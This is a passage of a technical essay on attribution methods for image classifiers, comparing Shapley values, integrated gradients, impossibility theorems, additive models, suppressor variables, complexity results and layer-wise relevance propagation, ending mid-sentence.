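Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among cooperating players. The method starts at the baseline, adds the inputs one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. It then averages each input's credit over all possible orders. If the first pixel is added before the second, it changes nothing, and the second pixel gets the whole 1. In the opposite order, the first pixel gets it. The average is ½ for each pixel.

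Integrated gradients fades the baseline into the image along a straight line and adds up the slopes on the way. With x′ for the baseline, the attribution of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

When the image has faded in by a fraction α, both pixels have the value α, and the slopes are α² and 2α². Integrating the slopes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives ⅓ and ⅔.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
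|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |

Of the four methods in this example, only Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, the rule that attributions add up to the score minus the baseline's score. Requiring completeness rules out the other two methods but leaves both ½ and ⅓ possible.

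The two complete methods differ because they use different images. Shapley values depend only on images where each pixel is fully present or fully absent. In those images x₂² equals x₂, so the models x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ have the same Shapley values. Integrated gradients also depends on the half-faded images, where x₂² and x₂ differ. Both calculations are correct, and the model does not determine whether the half-faded images should count.

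The division depends on the route taken from the baseline to the image. Brightening the first pixel fully and then the second gives them attributions of 0 and 1, and the reverse order gives 1 and 0. Shapley values average the attributions from these two routes, while integrated gradients takes the diagonal. Curved routes can produce every split between these extremes, and the two attributions always add up to 1.

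The division depends on the baseline image as well as the route. If the baseline has a black first pixel and a white second pixel, only the first pixel differs from the real image, and both complete methods give it all the credit. Integrated gradients gives zero credit to any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, the black fur of a cat in a photograph gets none, even if the network recognised the cat by its fur.

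Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what it means for a pixel to be absent. A program can replace the pixel with a value from another photograph, or with one that is likely given the rest of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their preprint survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two options generally give the same Shapley values only if the inputs are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. They list five such choices, including the baseline, the route, and the rule that methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation use to pass the score back through a network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

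For the linear model f = 4x₁ − 5x₂, with pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2 and a black baseline, occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. For the additive model f = 8x₁² − 5x₂ and the same image, the first three methods still give 2 and −1, but gradient times input gives 4 and −1. Once the baseline is chosen, curvature in a single pixel's term doesn't make the division ambiguous, but interactions between pixels do, because they produce effects that belong to several pixels together.

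The disagreement also occurs outside toy formulas. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the inputs in the same order.

### Why the local gradient does not settle the matter

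The gradient is an obvious candidate for the correct answer because it requires no baseline, route or order. In a network of rectified units, it gives the exact weights of the linear model that holds around the image, but those weights can be uninformative for two reasons.

One difficulty is saturation, where the score has levelled off. Suppose a score is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ indicate how clearly the front and back wheels of a bicycle are visible, from 0 to 1. Either wheel is enough for the full score. When both are fully visible, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Occlusion also gives each wheel zero, because the score stays at 1 when only one is hidden. But if both were hidden, the score would fall to 0. Shapley values and integrated gradients, measured from that baseline, both give each wheel ½. The gradient correctly describes the effect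 of a tiny change, but most people who ask why the network recognised a bicycle want to know something else.

The other reason is shattering, in which a network's gradients differ greatly between nearby inputs. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) found that in ordinary deep networks the similarity between these gradients decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. The weights can therefore change almost completely from one linear region to the next, which Hanin and Rolnick's counts of regions do not show. A heatmap of such a gradient would correctly describe the model at one image but be of little use for another image that looks the same to a person.

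"The Shattered Gradients Problem" mainly analyzes networks with random weights, before training, so it doesn't prove that the gradients of a trained classifier are noise. It also reports that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make gradients much more resistant to shattering. Residual networks and vision transformers both have these connections.

SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. This gives a cleaner heatmap, but someone has to choose how much noise to add, whereas the plain gradient requires no choices.

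### What an attribution reveals about the model's behaviour

Even if several divisions are equally correct, one of them might still be useful. People often read an attribution as a prediction of what the model would do if the image were slightly different. They may want to know whether the score would rise if a pixel became brighter, or whether it depends on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods can't reliably answer such questions.

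The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linearity here is a property of the method, not of the model. It means that for an additive model, the method gives each input the same attribution as it would if applied to that input's term alone.

A model with one pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let the pixel have the value 0.8 and the baseline be 0. Completeness then leaves no freedom, since the attribution must be f(0.8) − f(0). Three models could look like this:

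| Model | Score as the pixel goes from 0.7 to 0.9 | f(0.8) | f(0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | falls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | rises exactly as in A | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises one model's score and lowers the other's. Models A and C behave identically near the image, but their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the score at a distant baseline, and a sufficiently flexible model can have any score there, however it behaves near the image.

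Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose someone looks only at the attribution and then decides between two descriptions of the model, such as "the score rises with this pixel" and "the score falls". Let p be the probability of a correct decision for the hardest model of the first kind, and q the same for the hardest model of the second kind. Then

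p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 + 0, so both total 1. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that interval. A black image usually satisfies this, and so does a baseline drawn from the training images.
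- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with simple linear pieces elsewhere. Networks of rectified units of reasonable size satisfy this.

The model in the one-pixel example is additive, with no interactions, so there is no dispute about how to divide its score. Yet the division doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall if the pixel changed. Even if there were a correct division for a non-linear score, finding it would therefore not be enough to predict the model's behaviour.

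An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. For exclusive-or with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each input 0, although switching off either input would change the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that the theorem does not support.

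The theorem proves that methods with both completeness and linearity can't guarantee correct conclusions about a classifier's behaviour near an image. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is wrong because the two properties are compatible.

The guarantee also has to hold for the hardest model in the class, which training might never produce. One of Bilodeau and colleagues' two replies to this objection is a calculation for the simple models f = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

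Their other reply is a set of experiments. For images, they trained ten convolutional networks on each of three standard collections: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs. They tested each network on 20 images and a sample of 10 pixels. To find out how the network behaved, they changed one pixel at a time in small steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tried to tell from the attribution whether the score would rise and whether it was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Shapley values, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on simple tables of data. The results were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of the range.

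These experiments are a fair test of claims about single pixels, but people usually read a heatmap by regions. A region of several hundred pixels could be a good guide to the network's behaviour even if no single pixel in it is. The theorem also applies to groups of inputs, so a heatmap can't come with a general guarantee for regions either, but the experiments don't show how well heatmaps work for regions in practice.

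The theorem does not apply in two cases. If the model is linear, the attributions recover its behaviour exactly. If the question concerns only a sufficiently small change to the image, the gradient gives the correct answer, whereas complete and linear methods can still fail because they depend on the baseline.

A single method also cannot combine completeness with the gradient's local accuracy. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that, for piecewise linear models, no complete attribution can depend only on the weights of the linear model around the image. Within one linear region, those weights are the same for every image, so an attribution that depended only on them would be the same too. But a complete attribution has to add up to the score, which changes from image to image.

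The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then test it by running the model many times. To find out whether the score depends on a pixel, a program can try n random values of that pixel within a range of width δ. Suppose the score can't change faster than L per unit of brightness, and that a change of ε or more would matter. Then the program never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of

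1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The method needs the limit L because without it the score could change only within a range too narrow for random values to hit. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time. For a watermark of 10 pixels that can all vary together, the same settings require about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 20 pixels would take about 200 million. The method is therefore practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few inputs, but not for searching a whole photograph.

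### Attributing the score to sets of pixels

If x₁x₂² has no correct division between two pixels, the obvious alternative is to credit the pair. Game theory has an exact way of doing this, the Harsanyi dividend. The dividend of a set of inputs is the part of the score that appears only when all of them are present. For two inputs, with v for the score when only the listed inputs are present and all others are at the baseline, it is

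d(1, 2) = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

For f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1), each pixel alone has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1. For exclusive-or at the same point, each pixel has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −2. Shapley values split each dividend equally among the members of its set, so each pixel's attribution for exclusive-or is 1 − 1 = 0. The dividends are much more informative than these attributions because they show the two effects that cancel.

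Once someone has chosen a baseline, a non-linear score can be divided in exactly one way among sets of inputs, though not among single inputs. But the number of sets grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs form 3 non-empty sets, 20 form over a million, and the pixels of a photograph form far too many for any computer to process.

*H-Sets*, the method that Mehrotra and colleagues propose, looks for a few important sets instead. It works in two stages:

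1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into regions. In a region, the method starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradient and looks for pixels that interact with it. The test is the second derivative of the score with respect to both pixels, which measures how much a change in one alters the slope for the other. Pixels above a threshold join the set, and the search continues from them until the set reaches a maximum size, usually 2,000 or 3,000 pixels. The method builds five such sets.
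2. The method then fades the baseline into the image, as integrated gradients does, and measures how strongly the score responds when all the pixels in a set change together. It repeats this for random subsets of the set and adds up the results.

In a network of rectified units, second derivatives are all zero within each linear region, so they can't reveal interactions. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore replace each rectified unit with a smooth approximation before looking for interactions.

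They tested the method on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of two collections, with four convolutional networks. Their measure of faithfulness is how far a network's accuracy falls when a program replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding ones. *H-Sets* had the highest faithfulness on every network. Its advantage depends heavily on the starting pixels, however, as these results for photographs of birds show:

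| Network | Integrated gradients | H-Sets | H-Sets from random starting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| ResNet | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

When the search starts from random pixels, the sets are less faithful than plain integrated gradients on three of the four networks. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the single-pixel attributions that the method is meant to improve on. The method is also slow, taking 17 to 31 seconds for each bird photograph, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for integrated gradients.

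The method also doesn't compute true Harsanyi dividends. It takes absolute values and adds the results for subsets without the alternating signs, so no set can count against a class. Mehrotra and colleagues claim that the attributions never add up to more than the score minus the baseline's score. Exclusive-or is a counterexample, because for the image (1, 1) that difference is 0 but the method's value for the pair is positive. The search would also miss this pair, because it only accepts second derivatives above a positive threshold, and the second derivative of exclusive-or is −2. The method doesn't yet work for vision transformers.

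### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

All the disagreements so far concern one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, consider what happens when people train the same kind of model again with a different random seed. They prove that if two inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of inputs by importance can have all three of these properties:

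- faithful: it matches what each trained model actually relies on
- stable: it is the same for every retrained model
- complete: it ranks every pair of inputs (a different meaning from completeness as the rule that attributions add up).

The short proof uses two correlated inputs. Because they carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first input, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models. If it puts either input on top, it is unfaithful to one of the models, and if it ranks them as equal, it is incomplete.

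Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and treating inputs as tied when the average can't separate them. Most of their evidence comes from decision trees on tables of data. For neural networks, the result depends on the assumption that training makes one input in each correlated group dominate the others. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the result may well apply to image classifiers, but retraining a large network 25 times would take a lot of computation.

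This instability also occurs in linear models, so non-linearity is not its cause. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. The linear models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then give identical scores on every photograph, but each has a different exact division of the score between the pixels. For pixels whose correlation ρ is less than perfect, Caraker and colleagues use a standard result for linear models. The variance of the difference between the two estimated weights is at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 makes this minimum 50 times larger.

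## Is non-linearity really the cause?

Some non-linear models are easy to explain and some linear models are hard to explain, so non-linearity by itself can't be what makes a model a black box. These exceptions help identify which properties of an image classifier make its predictions difficult to explain.

### Non-linear models that people can read

Additive models, whose score is a constant plus one curve for each input, are the simplest exception to the first rule. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, trace these models from the smooth curves that statisticians fitted in the 1980s to the neural additive models of 2021, in which a separate neural network computes each curve. Such a curve may involve hundreds of rectified units, but it has only one input, so anyone can plot it as a line on a graph. A model with ten inputs needs ten graphs,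 which together show everything the model does. To explain a prediction, a reader looks up each input's value on its graph and adds the heights of the curves to the constant.

Decision trees are another exception. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and gives a fixed answer at the end of each branch. It is non-linear, because the answer jumps when an input crosses a threshold. Its inputs also interact, because the answer to one question determines which question comes next. A tree with three questions and four endings can fully describe exclusive-or, which no additive model can reproduce. It asks whether the first pixel is bright and then, on either branch, whether the second one is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes both small trees and additive models among interpretable models, and lists the search for good ones as one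 of the field's technical challenges.

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what makes linear models easy to understand in the first place. He finds several properties:

- The graph of the model is a flat surface, which people can picture for one or two inputs.
- Each weight has a plain meaning, namely how strongly the model counts that input.
- The contributions add up, without interactions.
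- The same change in an input changes the output by the same amount everywhere.

Only linear models have the last property. An additive model with curves lacks it, along with the flat surface and the single weight per input, but people can still read the model one graph at a time because it is additive. A decision tree isn't even additive, yet Räz treats it as a separate paradigm of interpretability. Linearity is therefore only one way for a model to be readable.

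### Ambiguity in additive models

Zhang and colleagues warn against calling additive models interpretable without qualification, because different sets of curves can fit the same data.

The simplest ambiguity is that constants can move between terms without changing the function. For example, f = 8x₁² − 5x₂ is the same function as (8x₁² + 3) + (−5x₂ − 3). For an image with pixel values 0.5 and 0.2, the first version gives contributions of 2 and −1, and the second gives 5 and −4. A common remedy is to require each term's curve to average zero over the data. Even without it, the ambiguity is mild, because moving a curve up or down doesn't change its shape or the difference in contribution between any two images.

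Concurvity is more serious. It occurs when the curves for some inputs can be combined to approximate a curve for another, so that training can move part of an effect from one graph to another with little change in the predictions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which the label depended directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 was the square of input 3 plus a little noise. A neural additive model with inputs 1, 5 and 6 had an average error of 0.528, and one with inputs 1, 3 and 6 had an error of 0.539, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. The same effect appears in the graph for input 5 in the first model and in the graph for input 3 in the second, and the difference in accuracy is hardly a reason to prefer either model. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

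But each of these two models is still easy to read, since its graphs show exactly how it computes its score. It is only unclear which one describes the data. Linear models have the same problem, for example when two pixels always have the same brightness, although Zhang and colleagues note that flexible curves make it worse.

### Lipton's case against linear models

Lipton argues that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also points out that people can't understand a model part by part unless each input means something to them, so some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features can't be understood this way.

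The last stage of a Fisher vector classifier, for example, splits the score exactly among 131,072 entries, but knowing that entry 70,312 contributed 0.004 doesn't explain why the classifier labeled the image a boat. The entries are obscure partly because non-linear steps produced them, but linear steps such as principal component analysis also produce features without names.

Finally, Lipton objects that weights depend on which other inputs the model has. In his example, a linear model predicts the risk of flu. If old people get vaccinated more often and also catch flu more often, a model without age as an input may give vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding age can make the weight negative.

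Räz replies that a large number of inputs makes every kind of model harder to understand, not just linear ones. For the flu example, he distinguishes understanding of a model, which means knowing what function it computes, from understanding with a model, which means learning something about the world from it. The positive weight for vaccination correctly describes the model, and people are misled only if they mistake it for a fact about vaccines. Räz treats engineered features as the same kind of issue, but this reply is weaker because, if the inputs have no names, people can calculate with the weights but still can't say what the model responds to.

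### Suppressor variables

A linear model can be misleading even if it has only two inputs and both have names. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a case with a label z that is either 1 or −1. The first input is the label plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second input is the noise alone, x₂ = η. The linear model f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the noise and recovers the label perfectly:

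| Label z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | Score x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The sign of x₁ alone gives the wrong label in the second and third rows. x₂ takes the same values for both labels, so it cannot predict the label on its own, yet its weight is as large as x₁'s. An input like this is called a suppressor variable.

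In a photograph, x₁ could be the brightness of a pixel on an object and x₂ the brightness of a pixel in the background. The noise would be the lighting, which affects both. With a baseline of zero, the attributions in the first row are 2.5 and −1.5. Someone who saw these as a heatmap would probably think the background is evidence against the class, although the background is equally bright with and without the object.

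This is not a result of poor training. Wilming and colleagues derive the weights of the best possible classifier for a more general version in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly shared. The ratio of the weights is

w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor gets a non-zero weight whenever the correlation is not zero. If c is 0.9 and the noise in the first input is twice as strong as in the second, the ratio is −1.8, so the uninformative input has the larger weight.

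A watermark that appears mainly on photographs of one class predicts the label in the training data, but a model that relies on it may fail on other photographs. A suppressor does not predict the label, yet a heatmap can highlight both in the same way. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, used synthetic images to test whether explanation methods wrongly highlight suppressors. They also describe how an explanation could mislead a doctor. Suppose that a blood marker indicates a disease, and that its normal level differs between men and women although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model would use the patient's sex to correct the marker. A doctor who saw that sex influenced the prediction might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

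### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) proposed a correction in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The weights show how to extract a signal from the inputs. The correction instead calculates how the signal appears in the inputs, which they call the pattern. For input j, the value of the pattern is the covariance between that input and the score:

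aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, the score equals z, which has a variance of 1 if both labels are equally common. The covariance of x₁ with the score is therefore 1, because x₁ contains z, and the covariance of x₂ with the score is 0, because the noise is independent of z. The weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), which assigns 0 to the suppressor, x₂. For any linear model, multiplying the covariance matrix of the inputs by the weights gives the whole pattern at once.

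Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon needs to know where a cognitive function originates, but the model could give a large weight to a place that only helps it cancel noise.

However, the pattern doesn't describe the model better than the weights do. Raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the score by 1, as the weight of x₂ indicates, even though its value in the pattern is zero. The pattern can also highlight an input that the model ignores. If a third input is another noisy copy of the label and has a weight of zero, its covariance with the score is still 1.

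Wilming and colleagues argue that suppressors refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion is right if interpreting a model means learning which inputs are related to the label. It doesn't follow if interpreting means learning how the model arrived at a score, because the weights show that exactly. Since the black-box problem concerns the model's own predictions, nameless features are better evidence than suppressors that a linear model can be opaque. Suppressors do show that even when a score can be divided exactly among the inputs, people need information about the data to understand why the model uses an input.

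### Interactions, size and names

These examples differ in more than linearity:

| Model | Linear | Interactions | Number of parts | Parts have names | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of ten measurements | yes | no | few | yes | yes |
| Additive model of ten measurements | no | no | few | yes | yes |
| Decision tree with four endings | no | yes | few | yes | yes |
| Linear classifier on a Fisher vector | yes | no | 131,072 | no | no |
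| Deep network on pixels | no | yes | very many | mostly not | no |

The readable models include linear and non-linear ones, with and without interactions, but all of them are small and have named parts. The two unreadable models are both large and made up mostly of unnamed parts, so the table can't show whether size or naming matters more.

Two other linear models partly separate the effect of size from the effect of meaningful input names. The first is very large, with a weight for every pixel, but its weights form a picture that a person can look at. The second has only five inputs, each a principal component of edge measurements. A person can do its arithmetic by hand and still not know what the inputs mean. Meaningful names therefore seem to matter even in a small model, while size may be less of an obstacle if a person can see how the parts are arranged.

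Interactions are easy to follow in the table only because the tree is so small. Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives a more precise idea of how much harder they make a large model to explain.

### How hard it is to find a short explanation

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, count one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions with less work in the worst case. They consider models whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is yes or no. Suppose a model answers yes if at least two of its three inputs are 1, and the image is (1, 1, 0). Their questions then have these answers:

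- What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the prediction? One, because switching off the first input leaves only one input on.
- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, whatever the others are? The first two. Such a set is a sufficient explanation.
- Does a proposed set guarantee the prediction? The first input alone does not, since the other two could both be 0.
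- If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? If the first input is 1, three of the four ways do.

A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but no known method finds one that quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can instead quickly check a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no. A #P-complete problem involves counting the solutions.

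Finding the smallest sufficient explanation can be harder still. The problem is to decide whether some set of at most k inputs keeps the prediction the same for every setting of the other inputs. This nests a search over settings inside a search over sets. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᴾ. As far as anyone knows, even a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step would need exponentially many such steps for the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ.

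Barceló and colleagues obtained these results, using a class of diagrams that includes decision trees:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Networks of rectified units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient explanation | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Check a proposed explanation | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
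| Count the ways to get a yes | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Linear models have an advantage in the second row because each free input has one worst value, regardless of the others. For example, suppose a model answers yes if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ − 4 is at least zero, and all three inputs in an image are 1. The program first fixes the input with the largest weight, x₁. With x₁ held at 1, the lowest possible score is 1, which occurs when the other two inputs are 0, so x₁ alone guarantees the answer.

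The results mostly support the common view that networks are harder to explain than linear models or trees. For counting, linear models are in the same complexity class as networks, but a computer can approximate the count efficiently only for linear models. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on the choice of questions and that it measures the worst case, not human understanding. The two can differ widely for a decision tree. Finding its smallest sufficient explanation is NP-complete, but a person can read a sufficient explanation directly from the tests along the branch that an image follows, though it may include an unnecessary input.

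### Curves compared with interactions

Unlike a linear model, a network has both curves and interactions. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) separate the two in the preprint *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* by studying neural additive models, first without interactions and then with a limited kind. They allow each free input to vary within a small range around its actual value. They test a proposed explanation with a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's prediction stays the same for every input in a given range. Each use of the verifier is called a verification query.

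For neural additive models without interactions, they cite a result by Bassan and colleagues that a program can find the smallest sufficient explanation with a number of verification queries that grows at most in proportion to the size of the problem. This is possible because, as in linear models, the most an input can lower the score does not depend on the other inputs, however irregular its curve is. Suppose a score is 1.0 above the threshold, and four inputs could lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first two can both vary, since together they lower the score by at most 0.5. If the third varied as well, the score could fall by 1.1, which could reverse the prediction. The smallest sufficient explanation therefore consists of the last two inputs.

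Refaeli and colleagues then allow terms that depend on several inputs, up to a fixed number called the order of the model. They prove that for some constant order, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem at the second level of the hierarchy, even if each term stays small as the total number of inputs grows. Under standard assumptions, the number of verification queries is then exponential in the worst case, as in a general network. The theorem does not establish that terms with only two inputs make the problem this hard.

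This partly supports the diagnosis Bach and colleagues made in 2015, because interactions require non-linearity. But the interactions, rather than the curves, make the shortest guaranteed explanation so hard to find. Curves also add difficulty, since a single verification query can already be NP-hard, but they do not cause the exponential growth in the number of queries.

The preprint also identifies two cases in which a linear number of rounds of queries is enough despite interactions.

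One method requires a stricter guarantee, which Refaeli and colleagues call strong sufficiency. The prediction must hold even if a free input takes different values in different terms of the model. In their example, a model has one term for inputs 1 and 2 and another for inputs 2 and 3, and only input 2 is free. If input 2 is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so inputs 1 and 3 are a sufficient explanation in the ordinary sense. Under strong sufficiency, the first term can use 0 while the second uses 1, which gives −4 and reverses the prediction. The stricter rule rejects some valid explanations, but it lets the method calculate each term's worst-case loss separately and add up the losses. An optimisation program then picks the smallest set of inputs that passes.

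In the other case, the interactions are sparse. The program links any two inputs that appear in the same term. If the terms involve inputs 1 and 2, inputs 2 and 3, and inputs 4 and 5, the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. The groups share no inputs, so their worst cases add up exactly, and the program can treat each group as a single term. This gives the true smallest explanation without the stricter rule, provided the largest group is small.

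Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, using models with pairs of inputs. They compared the results with two greedy methods, which start from all the inputs and drop one at a time as long as the verifier confirms the prediction. With sparse interactions, their explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets. For the COMPAS data on re-arrest, they used an average of 19.7% of the inputs, against 31.5% and 23.7% for the greedy methods. Strong sufficiency did less well, needing 50.6% of the inputs for a COMPAS model with every possible pair, against 50.3% and 39.9% for the greedy methods.

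Neither approach is practical for a large image classifier yet. Refaeli and colleagues concede that verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art networks, and their guarantees apply only to models built as sums of separate terms. Photographs are also unlikely to meet the sparsity condition, because each pixel interacts with its neighbours, those interact with theirs, and the links soon join the whole image into one group. In a Fisher vector classifier with non-overlapping patches and no normalisation, the pixels would form groups of 576, one for each 24-by-24 patch, but length normalisation links every patch to every other.

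## Layer-wise relevance propagation: tracing a score back to pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a classifier's score among the pixels by working backwards through the calculation that produced it. A program runs the classifier on the image and stores the result of every step. It then divides the score among the quantities in the last layer, divides each share among those in the layer below, and continues until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for neural networks and bag-of-words models. LRP needs only one backward pass, so it is practical for networks far too large for the verifiers used to find guaranteed explanations.

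### Conservation

The share of a neuron or pixel is its relevance, written R. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints on these numbers rather than as a single algorithm. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the score:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (one layer) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (the layer below) = … = Σₚ Rₚ (the pixels)

Layer-wise relevance propagation normally conserves relevance at each neuron, which is stricter than conserving only the total across each layer. The program must divide all of a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from the layer above.

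Conservation alone doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Suppose the two pixels in the linear model f = 4x₁ − 5x₂ contribute 2 and −1, for a score of 1. A program could ignore the signs and divide the score in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, giving ⅔ and ⅓. These shares add up to 1, but the second pixel gets a positive share even though it is evidence against the class. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that even assigning the entire score to the first pixel of every image would satisfy conservation.

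Bach and colleagues therefore suggest further constraints. For example, if a neuron has positive relevance and a positive sum of inputs, an input that contributes more to the sum should not get a smaller share of the relevance than one that contributes less. Many rules still satisfy these constraints, so someone has to choose between them.

### The propagation rules

Suppose neuron j receives a contribution zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ from each neuron i in the layer below, where aᵢ is the output of that neuron and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Neuron j adds up these contributions and a constant bⱼ, called the bias, to get zⱼ, and then applies its non-linear function. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

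Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The neuron's non-linear function does not appear in this formula. The function affects how much relevance the neuron has, but the program divides that relevance using only the separate terms of the sum inside it. The rule therefore works even for functions that jump or have no slope. For max-pooling, the same approach gives all the relevance to the largest member of the group. Bach and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with rectified units and one with a smooth S-shaped function, and the heatmaps were similar.

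LRP handles interactions by treating each neuron's output as if it split among the inputs in the same proportions as the neuron's weighted sum. This rule is a choice applied at every neuron, and it doesn't remove the ambiguity in dividing a non-linear score.

The basic rule loses some relevance to the bias, since the shares of the inputs add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). It can also produce enormous shares if positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

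Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The price is that some relevance disappears at each neuron, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

The alpha-beta rule avoids cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

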